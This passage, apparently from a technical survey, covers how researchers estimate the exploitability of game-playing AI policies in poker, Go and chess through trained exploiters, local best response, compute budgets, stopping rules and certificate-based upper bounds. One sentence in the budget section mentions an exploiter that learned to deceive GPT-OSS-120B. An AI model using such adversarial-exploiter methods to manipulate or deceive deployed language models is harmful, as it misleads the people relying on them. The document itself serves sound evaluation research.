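times as much computation as ordinary play. With two bet sizes, the multiplier is 2,653. With 56, it is 74,257.

Poker programs that solve the end of a hand during play solve it for all hands at once, so one calculation answers all 1,326 queries about a bet size. This lowers the multiplier to about $n + 1$, which is 3 for two bet sizes and 57 for 56. If every query needed its own search, the larger multipliers above would rule out LBR for a target that searches before each move.

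Suppose such a target needs one minute of computing per hand in ordinary play. A test of 50,000 deals, each played from both seats, contains 100,000 hands. With two bet sizes, the test would take 300,000 minutes, or about 208 days, on one machine. With 56 bet sizes, it would take nearly 11 years. The hands are independent, so 208 machines could finish the test with two bet sizes in about a day. This is why Lisý and Bowling expect LBR to be feasible on a cluster for any target that can play a hand within a few minutes on one of its machines.

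### What makes training expensive

An exploiter that learns by playing has to wait for the target's moves as well as its own. If it plays $G$ games with $m$ moves per side, and the exploiter and target take $t_E$ and $t_T$ seconds per move, the total is roughly

$$G \times m \times (t_E + t_T)$$

seconds of computing, plus the time spent updating the network. A target that searches for one second per move would need 347 machine-days to play a million games of 30 moves each. A network that answers in a hundredth of a second would need 3.5.

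Playing the games usually takes far more hardware than learning from them. In the published ISMCTS-BR experiments, about 128 chips generated games, while four chips of an older type trained the network. Faster game play is therefore likely to save more compute than a faster learning algorithm.

The target's compute per move matters much more if the exploiter also queries the target while planning. Using AlphaZero's network alone instead of its full search during planning cut the network evaluations spent on the target from about 320,000 per planned move to about 400.

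The rarity of the first win can affect the compute needed even more than the speed of play does. Suppose the target loses only to a sequence of ten particular moves, and an untrained exploiter picks each of them with a probability of 10%. The exploiter wins one game in $10^{10}$ and needs about $3 \times 10^{10}$ games for a 95% chance of at least one win. Against an easier version of the target that loses to three such moves, it needs about 3,000 games. Once it has learned those three moves, it may need to discover only one or two more at the next level. A curriculum like the one used against AlphaZero can therefore save far more compute than its extra stages use.

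The compute needed per game grows in proportion to the game's length. Longer games also slow the exploiter's learning, because it is harder to tell which of many moves decided the result.

Hidden information also increases the compute needed by exploiters that track the target's range. In Leduc poker, the target could be holding any of five cards, compared with 1,225 possible hands in hold'em. A Stratego player can arrange the 40 pieces in about $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ ways, far too many to list.

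### Stopping when the curve is flat

Researchers can stop the search early if the lower bound is enough to answer their question. For example, if they only want to know whether a poker program is more exploitable than one that always folds, which loses 750 mBB/h, they can stop once the bottom of the confidence interval for the exploiter's winnings passes that figure. They can also stop if the exploiter's winnings reach the maximum the rules allow, since no other exploiter could win more.

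Researchers usually stop the search when the learning curve flattens. A flat curve is no reason to stop if the exploiter still scores less against the target, on average, than a copy of the target would. A curve that flattens above that score is a better reason to stop, although the exploiter may have settled on one line of play too early.

The length of the flat stretch matters too. An exploiter that has trained for 100 GPU-days and hasn't improved in the last five might still improve after another 50. A stricter rule is to double the training and see how much the estimate rises. If it goes from 0.30 at 10 GPU-days to 0.38 at 20 and 0.40 at 40, the last doubling added only 0.02. Another doubling would take 40 more GPU-days and probably add little, unless the exploiter finds a different kind of weakness.

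### Stopping at a fixed budget

Researchers who compare many policies often can't wait for every curve to flatten. Holeček and Lisý give each policy the same budget instead. For two games too large for exact calculation, 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a five-by-five board, they train ten PPO exploiters from each seat for 3,000 gradient steps. Each exploiter then plays 100,000 games. They take the best result from each seat and add the two to get a lower bound on NashConv.

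One policy therefore requires 20 exploiters, 60,000 gradient steps and 2 million test games. The study covers five training methods with ten runs each, at three stages of training in both games. That makes 300 policies and 6,000 exploiters, so the total compute is large even if each exploiter uses little.

In Goofspiel, this gave exploitability estimates of 0.168 for NashDreamer combined with the R-NaD algorithm and 0.356 for R-NaD alone. Holeček and Lisý caution that such estimates are comparable only with others made with the same training budget, since more training could raise any of them.

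Even an equal budget doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because some policies take longer to exploit than others. In Timbers and colleagues' Leduc experiment, stopping early would have made the CFR+ policy look considerably less exploitable than always folding, although the two are almost equally exploitable. Repeating a comparison with two or three times the budget is a good check. If the order of the policies changes, the original budget was too small to rank them.

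### Stopping when several learners agree

A more elaborate rule runs several kinds of learner and stops when none of them is still improving. Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, use it to test policies for games with up to 10,000 similar agents. One agent tries to do better by deviating while all the others keep the target policy. Its exploitability estimate is the agent's extra payoff from deviating. (In Battle, a game between two teams, the figure is for a whole team.)

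The protocol has four steps:

1. Fix the policy of every agent except one.
2. Train three policies for the remaining agent from different starting points. One uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and one uses PPO. The third looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest estimated value.
3. Give each learner 50,000 games, and check that its result changed by less than 1% over the last 50 of its 200 training iterations.
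4. Take the highest of the three results, and average the payoffs with and without the deviation over 1,000 test games each.

PPO and the one-step learner each reached at least 97% of REINFORCE's result in two of the test games and at least 94% in Battle. This agreement makes it less likely that a failed run or a poor choice of algorithm badly distorted the estimate. The paper calls the result a tight lower bound, but it supports this only with the agreement between learners and doesn't compare them with an exact best response. The convergence check covers only the last quarter of training, so it could miss a learner that improves after a long flat stretch.

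### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose five exploiters all win about 0.2 points a game. We would expect this if the best response also wins 0.2, but equally if it wins 0.8 with a strategy that none of the five can find. Their agreement helps to distinguish the two cases only if at least one of them would probably have found the better strategy if it existed.

Repeating a run with only a new random seed is the least likely way to find a stronger exploiter. In the preprint of *Approximate Exploitability*, three separate runs against AlphaZero in chess gave similar results. But Timbers and colleagues think their exploiter failed against the stronger versions because it never won a game, and a new seed would probably not have changed that.

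Different algorithms can also miss the same weaknesses. REINFORCE and PPO both update a policy using the results of games it has played, so neither learns much about a winning line that the policy almost never tries. The one-step learner in the *Mean-Field Diffuser* protocol chooses actions with an estimated value function, and a similar function guides the target. If both functions underestimate the same opportunity, the learner won't exploit it.

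Researchers can sometimes tell that a learner is too weak. *Unified Policy Optimization for Continuous-action Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Tasks and Games* (2022) used SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, as its exploiter. SAC failed to exploit the trained agents well, particularly one of the agents in the game SimplePush. The paper still cites the learning curves as evidence that its training method makes agents harder to exploit. That may be true, but the curves are poor evidence for it because the exploiter was known to be weak.

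The exploiters should therefore differ in ways that could affect what they find. A search that models the target's replies can usefully complement a learner that only plays, as can an exploiter that starts from an earlier exploiter's weights alongside one that starts from random weights. Restricting the actions can also help. A version of LBR that could only fold or call beat the ARMAC policy after both versions that could bet had lost.

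### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers with a fixed amount of compute have to choose between more restarts, more methods and longer runs. Restarts help when success depends on luck. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, five independent runs have an 83% chance of finding at least one. But restarts are unlikely to help if every run is too short. If an exploiter typically needs five GPU-days to get its first wins, 50 runs of two GPU-days will probably all fail, while ten runs of ten GPU-days might succeed.

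Adding a second method helps when the first might have a blind spot. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a method can't find the weakness at all, and otherwise each run has a 50% chance of finding it. Ten runs of that method have a 60% chance of finding it, and a thousand more would hardly raise that chance. Five runs each of two such methods have an 82% chance if their blind spots are independent, but still only 60% if they have the same blind spot.

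For a budget of 100 GPU-days, one reasonable division is:

1. **Cheap checks (10 GPU-days).** Test the code against trivial policies, then run any existing exploiters and several versions of LBR or another quick search.
2. **Short runs (30).** Train three different methods from five starting points each, for two GPU-days per run.
3. **Longer runs (40).** Continue four of the runs for ten more GPU-days each, keeping at least one from every method.
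4. **One extension (15).** Continue the best run, which takes it from 12 GPU-days to 27 and so more than doubles its training.
5. **Final test (5).** Measure the chosen exploiter on new games, to avoid the bias from selecting the best run.

These proportions are a starting point. The final test may need a larger share if the target is slow, and fewer, longer runs would be better if two GPU-days is too short for any run to win a game. The time the exploiter needed to start winning against a weaker version of the target is a good guide to run length. Keeping a run from every method in the third step also helps avoid dropping methods that start slowly. For example, the exploiter that learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B did badly for its first 50 training steps.

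The checks that take little compute can't replace the rest of the search. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses a shortcut that looks for the best response only among policies already computed. This shortcut shows whether training is progressing, but not how close the estimate is to what a true best response would win. The paper therefore uses exact exploitability to compare algorithms.

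### Plotting the estimate against compute

A plot of the lower bound against compute is more informative than the final value alone, because it shows whether the estimate was still rising when the search stopped. The horizontal axis should use a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of compute takes up the same width. It should include the compute used for failed runs and for finding good settings. Plotting only the successful run would understate the compute needed to find the exploit.

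The plot's main line should show the best lower bound so far, with a fainter line for each run. A single run can get worse as its policy changes, but the best bound never falls, because researchers can keep the earlier exploiter. They should measure each new best exploiter on new games, or lucky results will inflate the bound. Averaging several recent results makes the end of each run's curve more reliable. *Approximate Exploitability* generally averages over the last five versions of the network, which together cover about 5 million training positions.

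GPU-days become hard to interpret as hardware improves, so researchers should also report the number of games played and the number of queries to the target policy. Gradient steps alone are not enough, because the amount of play and search per step can differ greatly between methods.

Extending the curve to the level it seems to be approaching gives a forecast, which isn't a lower bound because no exploiter has won that much. The forecast can also be much too low. A curve for the passing exploiter would have levelled off once it was winning almost every game against KataGo, and after the passing rule it would have dropped to zero, with no sign that a different exploiter would later win by trapping rings.

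## How close the estimates come to the true value

Researchers can directly check how close an estimate is to a policy's true exploitability only if they know the true value. This limits the checks to small games and to very simple policies in larger ones, where good methods usually find more than 90% of the true value. For strong programs in large games, the main evidence is how much the estimate changes with the method, and for the poker program Slumbot it changed by a factor of almost eight.

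### Targets with a known exploitability

*Approximate Exploitability* compares ISMCTS-BR, the exploiter that combines search with a neural network, with exact best responses in many games. In Leduc poker and Goofspiel, it won 95% to 98% of what a best response would win, which was typical of its results against random play. It won 96% to 99% on small maps in Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive they usually can't see. It reached 90% in chess and 100% in Go, assuming that a best response would beat a random player every time.

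A random player behaves the same way in every situation, so it is an easy test. Timbers and colleagues therefore also tested ISMCTS-BR on policies from ten iterations of CFR+, which respond to the state of the game but still have clear weaknesses. It found between 94.9% and 99.9% of these policies' exploitability, again in Goofspiel and on small Scotland Yard maps.

Limit hold'em is the largest game with hidden information in which researchers have compared both LBR (local best response) and ISMCTS-BR with exact values. The table gives NashConv, which is twice the exploitability, in mBB/h and includes results from the 2020 preprint of *Approximate Exploitability*.

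| Target | True value | LBR | ISMCTS-BR, preprint | ISMCTS-BR, published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,310 (99%) | 1,610 (69%) | 2,270 (97%) |
| Plays at random | 8,800 | 5,690 (65%) | 8,710 (99%) | 7,960 (90%) |

LBR does well against always-call because its assumption that the target will check or call to the end is correct. LBR also leaves out its own later bets, but this does no harm here. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet and the target calls them all, so betting now doesn't change what the exploiter can gain by betting later. LBR therefore follows the best policy, which is to raise whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. The missing 20 mBB/h could be sampling error, since Timbers and colleagues say only that the standard error was below 30.

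Because of the same assumption, LBR misses a third of the possible winnings against random play. A random player facing a bet folds about a third of the time, even with a strong hand. If the exploiter bets once in each of three rounds, the target folds at some point in about $1 - (2/3)^3 \approx 70\%$ of hands. LBR counts only the chance of a fold in reply to its next bet, so it gives up hands it could have won by betting again.

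ISMCTS-BR can learn to keep betting, but it has to learn how likely each hand is to win, which LBR calculates exactly. That may be why it did worse than LBR against always-call. Between the two versions of the study, its results rose by 28 percentage points against always-call and fell by 9 against random play, so the ratios depend on the training runs and settings as well as on the algorithm.

In no-limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 49.7 big blinds per hand from a target that always calls, about as much as LBR's 49.0 and close to the true value of about 50. Against a target that calls half the time and raises half the time, LBR won only 24.4, and Lisý and Bowling concluded that this policy seemed less exploitable than always calling. But ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 against such a target, so most of the apparent difference probably came from LBR's weakness. (The comparison is approximate, because the two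 studies may not have let the target choose from the same raises.)

### The estimates for Slumbot

Nobody knows the true exploitability of Slumbot. The published lower bounds are for two versions of it. Lisý and Bowling tested the 2016 original, while Timbers and colleagues and Milec and colleagues used a newer reproduction, which runs the 2016 data files with updated code and the settings that Slumbot's author thought fitted best.

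| Version | Exploiter | Winnings, mBB/h |
|---|---|---|
| Original | LBR, fold or call in every round | 522 |
| Original | LBR, 56 bet sizes in every round | 763 |
| Original | LBR, 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 3,763 |
| Original | LBR, pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | 4,020 |
| Reproduction | ISMCTS-BR, pot-sized and all-in bets in every round | 1,259 |
| Reproduction | LBR, pot-sized and all-in bets in every round | 1,388 |
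| Reproduction | CDBR, pot-sized and all-in bets in every round | 1,774 |

*Approximate Exploitability* presents ISMCTS-BR's 1,259 as an improvement over the 522 and 763 that LBR won without restrictions on particular rounds. It attributes LBR's much higher results with such restrictions to tuning by hand. But Milec and colleagues later ran LBR against the reproduction, also without tuning it by round, and LBR won 1,388. This removes the evidence that ISMCTS-BR is better than LBR, but it doesn't show that LBR is better, because the ISMCTS-BR result has no confidence interval.

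The results also limit how close the weaker estimates can be to the true value. The original Slumbot loses at least about 4,000 mBB/h to a best response, so the estimate of 522 is at most about 13% of its exploitability. CDBR won 1,774 against the reproduction, so the ISMCTS-BR estimate is at most about 71% of the reproduction's exploitability. The true percentages may be much lower.

### Accuracy against stronger targets

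In no-limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 99% of the possible amount from always-call but at most about 71% from Slumbot. High accuracy against a simple policy therefore doesn't reliably carry over to a strong one.

Simple targets are easier to exploit because they make large mistakes in almost every hand. The exploiter gets useful feedback from nearly every game, and even a poor choice among several good actions will win something. A strong target may have only a few large weaknesses, which the exploiter reaches by playing a particular sequence of moves, and if it doesn't find that sequence it may win nothing.

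LBR also did worse against stronger targets, such as CFR's later policies in Leduc poker and the no-limit program that doesn't merge hands. That program considers only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. An exact best response limited to these four actions would win 90 mBB/h from it, but LBR with the same actions lost 536 mBB/h.

Researchers have tested accuracy on simple targets in large games and somewhat better ones in small games. They haven't tested it on strong targets in large games, because nobody can calculate the true value there. Too few of the targets are trained neural networks. The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* reports that ISMCTS-BR found 93% of the true value in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice against networks trained with A2C, a reinforcement-learning method, but these networks were slightly more exploitable than random play.

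Rudolph and colleagues' software computes exploitability exactly, which allows a harder test of the estimates. To check their implementation of MMD, a policy-gradient method, they trained policies in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Abrupt Dark Hex and estimated their exploitability at about 0.14 and 0.20. An earlier study of MMD had reported 0.15 and 0.20. This agreement is good evidence that they implemented MMD correctly, but both sets of estimates could still be too low. An exact calculation for the same policies takes less than two minutes and would show whether they are.

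Percentages become less useful as a target approaches optimal play. If an exploiter wins 0.01 points less than a best response would, the shortfall is 1% of the true value for a target with an exploitability of 1, but 50% for a target with an exploitability of 0.02. Researchers should therefore report the absolute shortfall as well as the percentage.

### Why exploiters fall short

The no-limit program that doesn't merge hands also helps to separate two causes of a loose bound. With only four actions available, no exploiter could win more than 90 mBB/h against it, but LBR won 2,403 when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. Restricting the exploiter to the program's own bet sizes therefore leaves out at least 2,313 mBB/h of exploitability. With the four actions, LBR lost 536 mBB/h, which is 626 below the maximum of 90, and this gap comes from its short look-ahead and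 crude assumptions.

The exploiter can find most of the weakness without using all 56 bet sizes. LBR won 1,849 mBB/h with seven options: folding, calling, the smallest legal bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and going all-in. A few well-chosen sizes that the target policy doesn't account for can win more than many similar ones.

Researchers can isolate other causes in the same way, by changing one part of the exploiter and keeping the rest fixed.

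| Cause | Change to the exploiter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | Allow 56 bet sizes instead of four actions | From at most 90 mBB/h to 2,403 |
| Short look-ahead and wrong values | Replace LBR with an exact best response using the same actions | From −536 mBB/h to 90 |
| Limited network | Replace the network with a lookup table, in Leduc poker against random play | From 86% of the true value to 99.6% |
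| Poor exploration | Train on a curriculum, in Go against AlphaZero | From 20–40% of games won to about 90% |
| Wrong model of the target | Simulate KataGo's search instead of using its network alone | From 15% of games won to 88% |

Look-ahead and value errors share a row because they are hard to separate. If the exploiter had exact values for how much it could win from each position, looking one action ahead would be enough. Searching further helps because it replaces some estimated values with the results of actual play.

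In the preprint's lookup-table test on Leduc poker, ISMCTS-BR estimated NashConv at 4.07 with a neural network and 4.72 with a table. The true value is 4.74, so nearly all the shortfall came from the network, even though the game is tiny. A table isn't practical in a large game, so researchers can only try other networks or train for longer.

The effects in the table don't add up to a total, because fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, LBR won less from Slumbot when it could bet in every round. Someone who tests extra actions with a weak search may therefore wrongly conclude that the actions don't matter.

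### Upper bounds

To show that a lower bound is tight, researchers need an upper bound close to it. The rules give a very weak one. A no-limit player can't lose more than a stack of 200 big blinds in a hand, so Slumbot's exploitability is at most 200,000 mBB/h. The best lower bound for the original Slumbot is about 4,000 mBB/h, so the range between the two bounds is far too wide to be useful.

One way to get a tighter upper bound is to give the exploiter more information than the rules allow, such as the target's hidden cards. The best policy with this extra information must win at least as much as the best legal policy, because the exploiter can ignore the extra information. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, where the target picks each option half the time, an exploiter that sees the target's card wins 0.5 chips per game from the second seat, while the true best response wins 0.417.

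This bound can also be very loose. Against always-call in no-limit hold'em, an exploiter that sees the target's cards can wait until all the public cards are out, then go all-in whenever it is certain to win. It wins about 100 big blinds per hand, twice the true value. The bound is valid only if the calculation finds the best possible policy with the extra information. A trained exploiter that sees the cards gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it may play badly and it uses information the rules hide.

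### Regret bounds

Some training methods come with an upper bound on exploitability. It depends on each player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned during training by using the best single policy in every iteration. Suppose two players train against each other for $T$ iterations and their total regrets are $R_1$ and $R_2$. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each player's policies over the whole run then satisfies

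$$e(\bar{\pi}) = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{2T}.$$

This follows because the best single policy against everything the opponent played is a best response to the opponent's average policy. Adding the two regrets also cancels the payoffs the players received, since one player's gains were the other's losses. If the players' total regrets after 1,000 iterations are 12 and 8, the exploitability of the average policies is $20/2000 = 0.01$.

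Measuring the regrets exactly requires a best response over the whole game, so the equation alone doesn't save any work. The useful part is a mathematical guarantee that regret can't exceed a certain amount. The standard guarantee for CFR limits player $i$'s average regret to

$$\frac{\Delta\,|I_i|\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, $|I_i|$ is the player's number of information states and $A$ is the largest number of actions in any of them.

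This guarantee is far too loose in a large game. Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has 23.3 million information states, at most nine actions and payoffs from −1 to 1. After 512 iterations, the formula gives an upper bound of about 3 million on the exploitability of CFR's average policy. The maximum possible exploitability is 1, and Rudolph and colleagues calculated the policy's exact exploitability as 0.016. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about $5 \times 10^{19}$ iterations.

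A proof that a method eventually reaches an equilibrium is even weaker evidence of how exploitable its policy is at a particular moment. Fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the opponent's past average, has such a proof. After 512 iterations in the same game, its exploitability was still 0.287, compared with 0.0004 for a faster variant of CFR.

Methods that sample only part of the game in each iteration have the same problem. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, note that the guarantees for such methods are vacuous until they have visited at least as many information states as the game contains. The guarantees also apply to the average policy, so a network trained to imitate that average needs a separate bound on its errors.

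### Certificates

Zhang and Sandholm propose bounding exploitability by exploring only part of the game tree and assigning every unexplored branch a lowest and a highest possible payoff. The explored part and a pair of policies form a certificate if they prove that neither player could gain more than a stated amount by deviating.

Checking a certificate takes time proportional to the size of the explored part. To estimate how much an exploiter could win, the program assumes that every unexplored branch gives the exploiter its highest possible payoff, then computes an exact best response. The true payoffs can't be higher, so the result is an upper bound whatever the policies do in those branches.

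Suppose a game's payoffs range from −1 to 1, and the exploiter plays both seats equally often. The calculation for a fixed target could go as follows:

1. Assume that the exploiter gets −1 in every unexplored branch and compute its best response. It wins 0.05 on average, so the target's exploitability is at least 0.05.
2. Find the highest probability with which any exploiter could reach an unexplored branch. Suppose it is 0.02.
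3. Raise the payoff in those branches from −1 to 1. This can add at most $0.02 \times 2 = 0.04$ to any exploiter's winnings.

No exploiter could win more than 0.05 under the first assumption, so none can win more than 0.09 under the second. The true exploitability lies between 0.05 and 0.09. Computing a new best response with the higher payoffs may narrow this range, because an exploiter that often reaches the unexplored branches may have to win less elsewhere.

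The 0.05 in the first step must come from an exact best response in the explored part of the game. If it came from a trained exploiter, a better exploiter might win 0.30 there, and the upper limit of 0.09 would then be wrong.

The 0.02 is also hard to obtain because it must hold for every possible exploiter. Rare cards or unlikely actions by the target can make a branch hard to reach, but the exploiter controls its own choices. If researchers leave out one opening bet size in no-limit hold'em, an exploiter can choose that bet whenever it has the chance. The restricted bet lists that make LBR and ISMCTS-BR practical therefore still give a valid lower bound, but they can't give a certificate unless researchers have another way to bound the payoffs after the missing bets.

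### When exploring a small part is enough

Zhang and Sandholm prove that some kinds of games have small certificates. In a game with no chance or hidden information, where the players alternate and every position has the same number of moves, a certificate needs only about $\sqrt{N}$ of the tree's $N$ nodes. To prove that a player can secure a result, a program only has to check one good move for that player in each position and all of the opponent's replies.

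They also show that games in which each player makes a single simultaneous choice have approximate certificates of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed gain from deviating. Ignoring constant factors, a game with a trillion outcomes would need about 0.3% of them for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 28% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A similar result covers longer games if the players learn very little as they play.

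Other games have no small certificate. In Zhang and Sandholm's example, two players play matching pennies many times. After each round, the second player learns what the first chose, but the first doesn't learn what the second chose. The first player has to remain unpredictable after almost every history, so almost every branch has a real chance of occurring. For small $\varepsilon$, a certificate must therefore contain nearly the whole tree.

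The experiments produced exact certificates for several small games. The algorithm starts with only the root of the game tree. It repeatedly finds each player's optimal play under assumptions that favour that player, then explores the branches this play would reach. It stops when all of those branches have already been explored.

| Game | Nodes in the game | Share in the certificate found | Share after removing unnecessary nodes |
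|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, six cards, second player sees each bid | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, six cards | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, five cards, prizes in random order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks, unlimited raises | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Hidden bids and random prizes both made the certificates larger. The Leduc game is infinite because players can keep raising forever, so its percentages are for a version with at most 12 consecutive raises. The algorithm never had to search beyond 12, even though there is no limit on how much a player can win in the full game.

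These savings are not enough for no-limit hold'em, where even the square root of the number of game states is about $2.5 \times 10^{82}$. Exploring that many states at three billion a second would take more than $10^{65}$ years.

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a certificate whose size is within a small constant factor of the smallest. A program that can learn the rules only by playing may need time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate. It also has to estimate the probabilities of chance events from samples, so its certificate holds only with a certain level of confidence.

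### Bounds for a given neural policy

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm looks for policies that are easy to certify, whereas researchers measuring exploitability have to take the target policy as it is. The size of the certificate then depends on how much the target randomises. The certificate can leave out any branch the target never enters, but a typical neural policy gives every legal action positive probability, so an exact certificate has to cover everything the rules allow. An approximate certificate can leave out sufficiently unlikely branches. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether there is an easy way to find the smallest explored part of the game that certifies a given pair of policies.

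Later work gives an upper bound for policies that learn by imitation. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, consider policies trained on examples from experts who play an equilibrium. They measure the imitation error $\varepsilon$ by adding up the differences between a policy's action probabilities and its expert's, then averaging over the situations the experts reach. If each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do, the most that any one player can gain by deviating is at most

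$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of players, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step into the future.

The bound guarantees a small gain only if the imitation is extremely accurate. With two players and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible gain is 200 points, and guaranteeing a gain of at most 1 point requires an imitation error of at most 0.000025.

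The assumption about the experts is even more restrictive. In poker and rock-paper-scissors, the best policy depends on what the opponent does. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how far a player's best response can move when the opponents' policies change slightly. In rock-paper-scissors, this term stays large however good the imitation is. Any mixture of moves is a best response to an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but if the opponent plays rock even slightly more often, the best response is to always play paper. As a result, the bound stays above 1.3 points even as the true exploitability approaches zero.

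Bergerault and colleagues show that a policy trained to imitate experts can match them exactly in every situation the experts reach and still lose heavily to an exploiter. The exploiter can steer the game into a situation that the experts never reach, where the policy has no examples to imitate.

As of October 2026, no published method appears to give a useful upper bound on the exploitability of an arbitrary neural policy in a game as large as Go or no-limit hold'em.

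## What a failed search for an exploiter shows

When a search for an exploiter fails, it is tempting to conclude that the target is hard to exploit. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A search of this kind found no serious exploit.
2. If the target had a serious exploit, the search would probably have found one.
3. Therefore, the target probably has no serious exploit.

Researchers can check the first premise by playing a match, once they have decided how much an exploiter must win to count as serious. The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, because even an exploiter that resigned every game would satisfy the first against any target. The second premise is much harder to check because it concerns exploits that nobody has seen.

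A search's detection power is the probability that it finds an exploit of a given size if one exists. The same search can have high power for one kind of exploit and none for another.

### How much a failure should lower the probability

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a serious exploit exists, and let $d$ be the search's detection power. The search can fail because there is nothing to find, which has probability $1-p$, or because it misses an exploit that exists, which has probability $p(1-d)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an exploit exists after a failed search is

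$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

(This assumes that the search never reports an exploit that isn't there. Testing the best exploiter again on new games makes such errors rare.)

If the probability was 80% before the search, a failure changes it as follows:

| Detection power | Probability of a serious exploit after the failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

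If a search finds half of all serious exploits, its failure barely lowers the probability that the policy has one. The search would have to find about 94% of them for a failure to bring that probability below one in five.

Researchers are usually unsure of the detection power too. Suppose a method has a power of 95% if it suits the target and 10% if it doesn't, and both cases are equally likely. One failure lowers the probability of an exploit from 80% to 66%. A second failure with the same method lowers it only to 62%, because the first failure already made it more likely that the method doesn't suit the target.

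The conclusion also depends on how likely an exploit was before the search. A deterministic Go program almost certainly loses to some sequence of moves. If researchers start with a 99.9% probability that such a sequence exists, a failed search with 95% power lowers that probability only to 98%. For such games, a more useful question is whether someone with a given budget could find an exploit against the target.

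### Two poker programs that beat local best response

The no-limit program that doesn't merge hands plays with stacks of 100 big blinds, half the usual size. Even so, its policy took about 14 CPU-years to compute and fills almost two terabytes. The table compares LBR's winnings in mBB/h against this program and against DeepStack, as Moravčík and colleagues report them.

| LBR's options | Program that doesn't merge hands | DeepStack |
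|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in in the last two rounds | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes in the second round only | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

In the first two rows, LBR lost heavily to both programs. But with 56 bet sizes to choose from, it beat the program that doesn't merge hands, winning more than three times what a player loses by folding every hand. A researcher who had stopped after the first two rows might have called both programs hard to exploit, and would have been badly wrong about this one.

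The failed tests also missed a smaller weakness. Lisý and Bowling calculated that an exact best response using the four actions in the second row wins 90 mBB/h. Playing more hands would not have helped LBR find either weakness.

The size of LBR's loss is not evidence of the target's strength, since a copy of the target would have broken even. A loss of 536 is therefore no stronger evidence than a loss of 5.

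DeepStack is a harder case because LBR failed against it in every setting. The last two rows are real evidence in its favour. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR had won at least 2,400 mBB/h from the program that doesn't merge hands and from all four competition programs, so it is good at detecting the large weaknesses that such programs share. DeepStack's design makes these weaknesses less likely, since it works out a new response to an unfamiliar bet instead of translating the bet into a familiar one. Moravčík and colleagues included the second-round setting because DeepStack depends most on its neural networks there.

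The tests are much weaker evidence against weaknesses of a few hundred mBB/h. With the four actions in the second row, LBR fell 626 mBB/h short of the best response to the program that doesn't merge hands. If it fell equally short against DeepStack, a best response with those actions would win about 240 mBB/h. Nobody knows whether it did, but the test gives no reason to rule it out.

Moravčík and colleagues leave open whether DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or whether finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search. They also prove that DeepStack's method has low exploitability if its value function is accurate and it computes for long enough at each decision. But DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, and they acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

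### Later evidence on DeepStack

Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, rebuilt DeepStack from its published description. The rebuilt program won 536 ± 68 mBB/h against a version of LBR that could only fold or call. (The match with the earlier 536 is a coincidence.) But it lost 63 ± 40 mBB/h to a later version of Slumbot over 150,000 hands.

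If Slumbot really beats the rebuilt program, it exposes a weakness that LBR missed. But the evidence that it does is weak. The figures after the ± are single standard errors, so the 95% interval for Slumbot's winnings runs from about −15 to 141. The rebuilt program also differs from DeepStack. For example, it uses a neural network for part of the calculation in the third betting round, where DeepStack solves a simplified version of the rest of the hand.

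Zarick and colleagues also built an improved program, Supremus, which won 951 ± 96 from the same version of LBR and 176 ± 44 from Slumbot. LBR lost to both Supremus and DeepStack, so neither result gives a positive lower bound on exploitability, and the margins can't show which program is less exploitable, although the paper describes Supremus as less exploitable than DeepStack against LBR. The result against Slumbot is better evidence that Supremus is the stronger player, but a stronger player isn't necessarily less exploitable.

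### A chess search that never got started

In the preprint of *Approximate Exploitability*, the exploiter failed against the later chess versions of AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues think it had too few wins to learn from. They did not test this explanation, but there is independent evidence that the search was unlikely to find a weakness even if one existed.

With its full search, AlphaZero could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Stockfish has many higher levels, so an opponent that beats AlphaZero was almost certainly available to download. The exploiter's failure to find a policy that beats AlphaZero is therefore not evidence that AlphaZero was hard to exploit.

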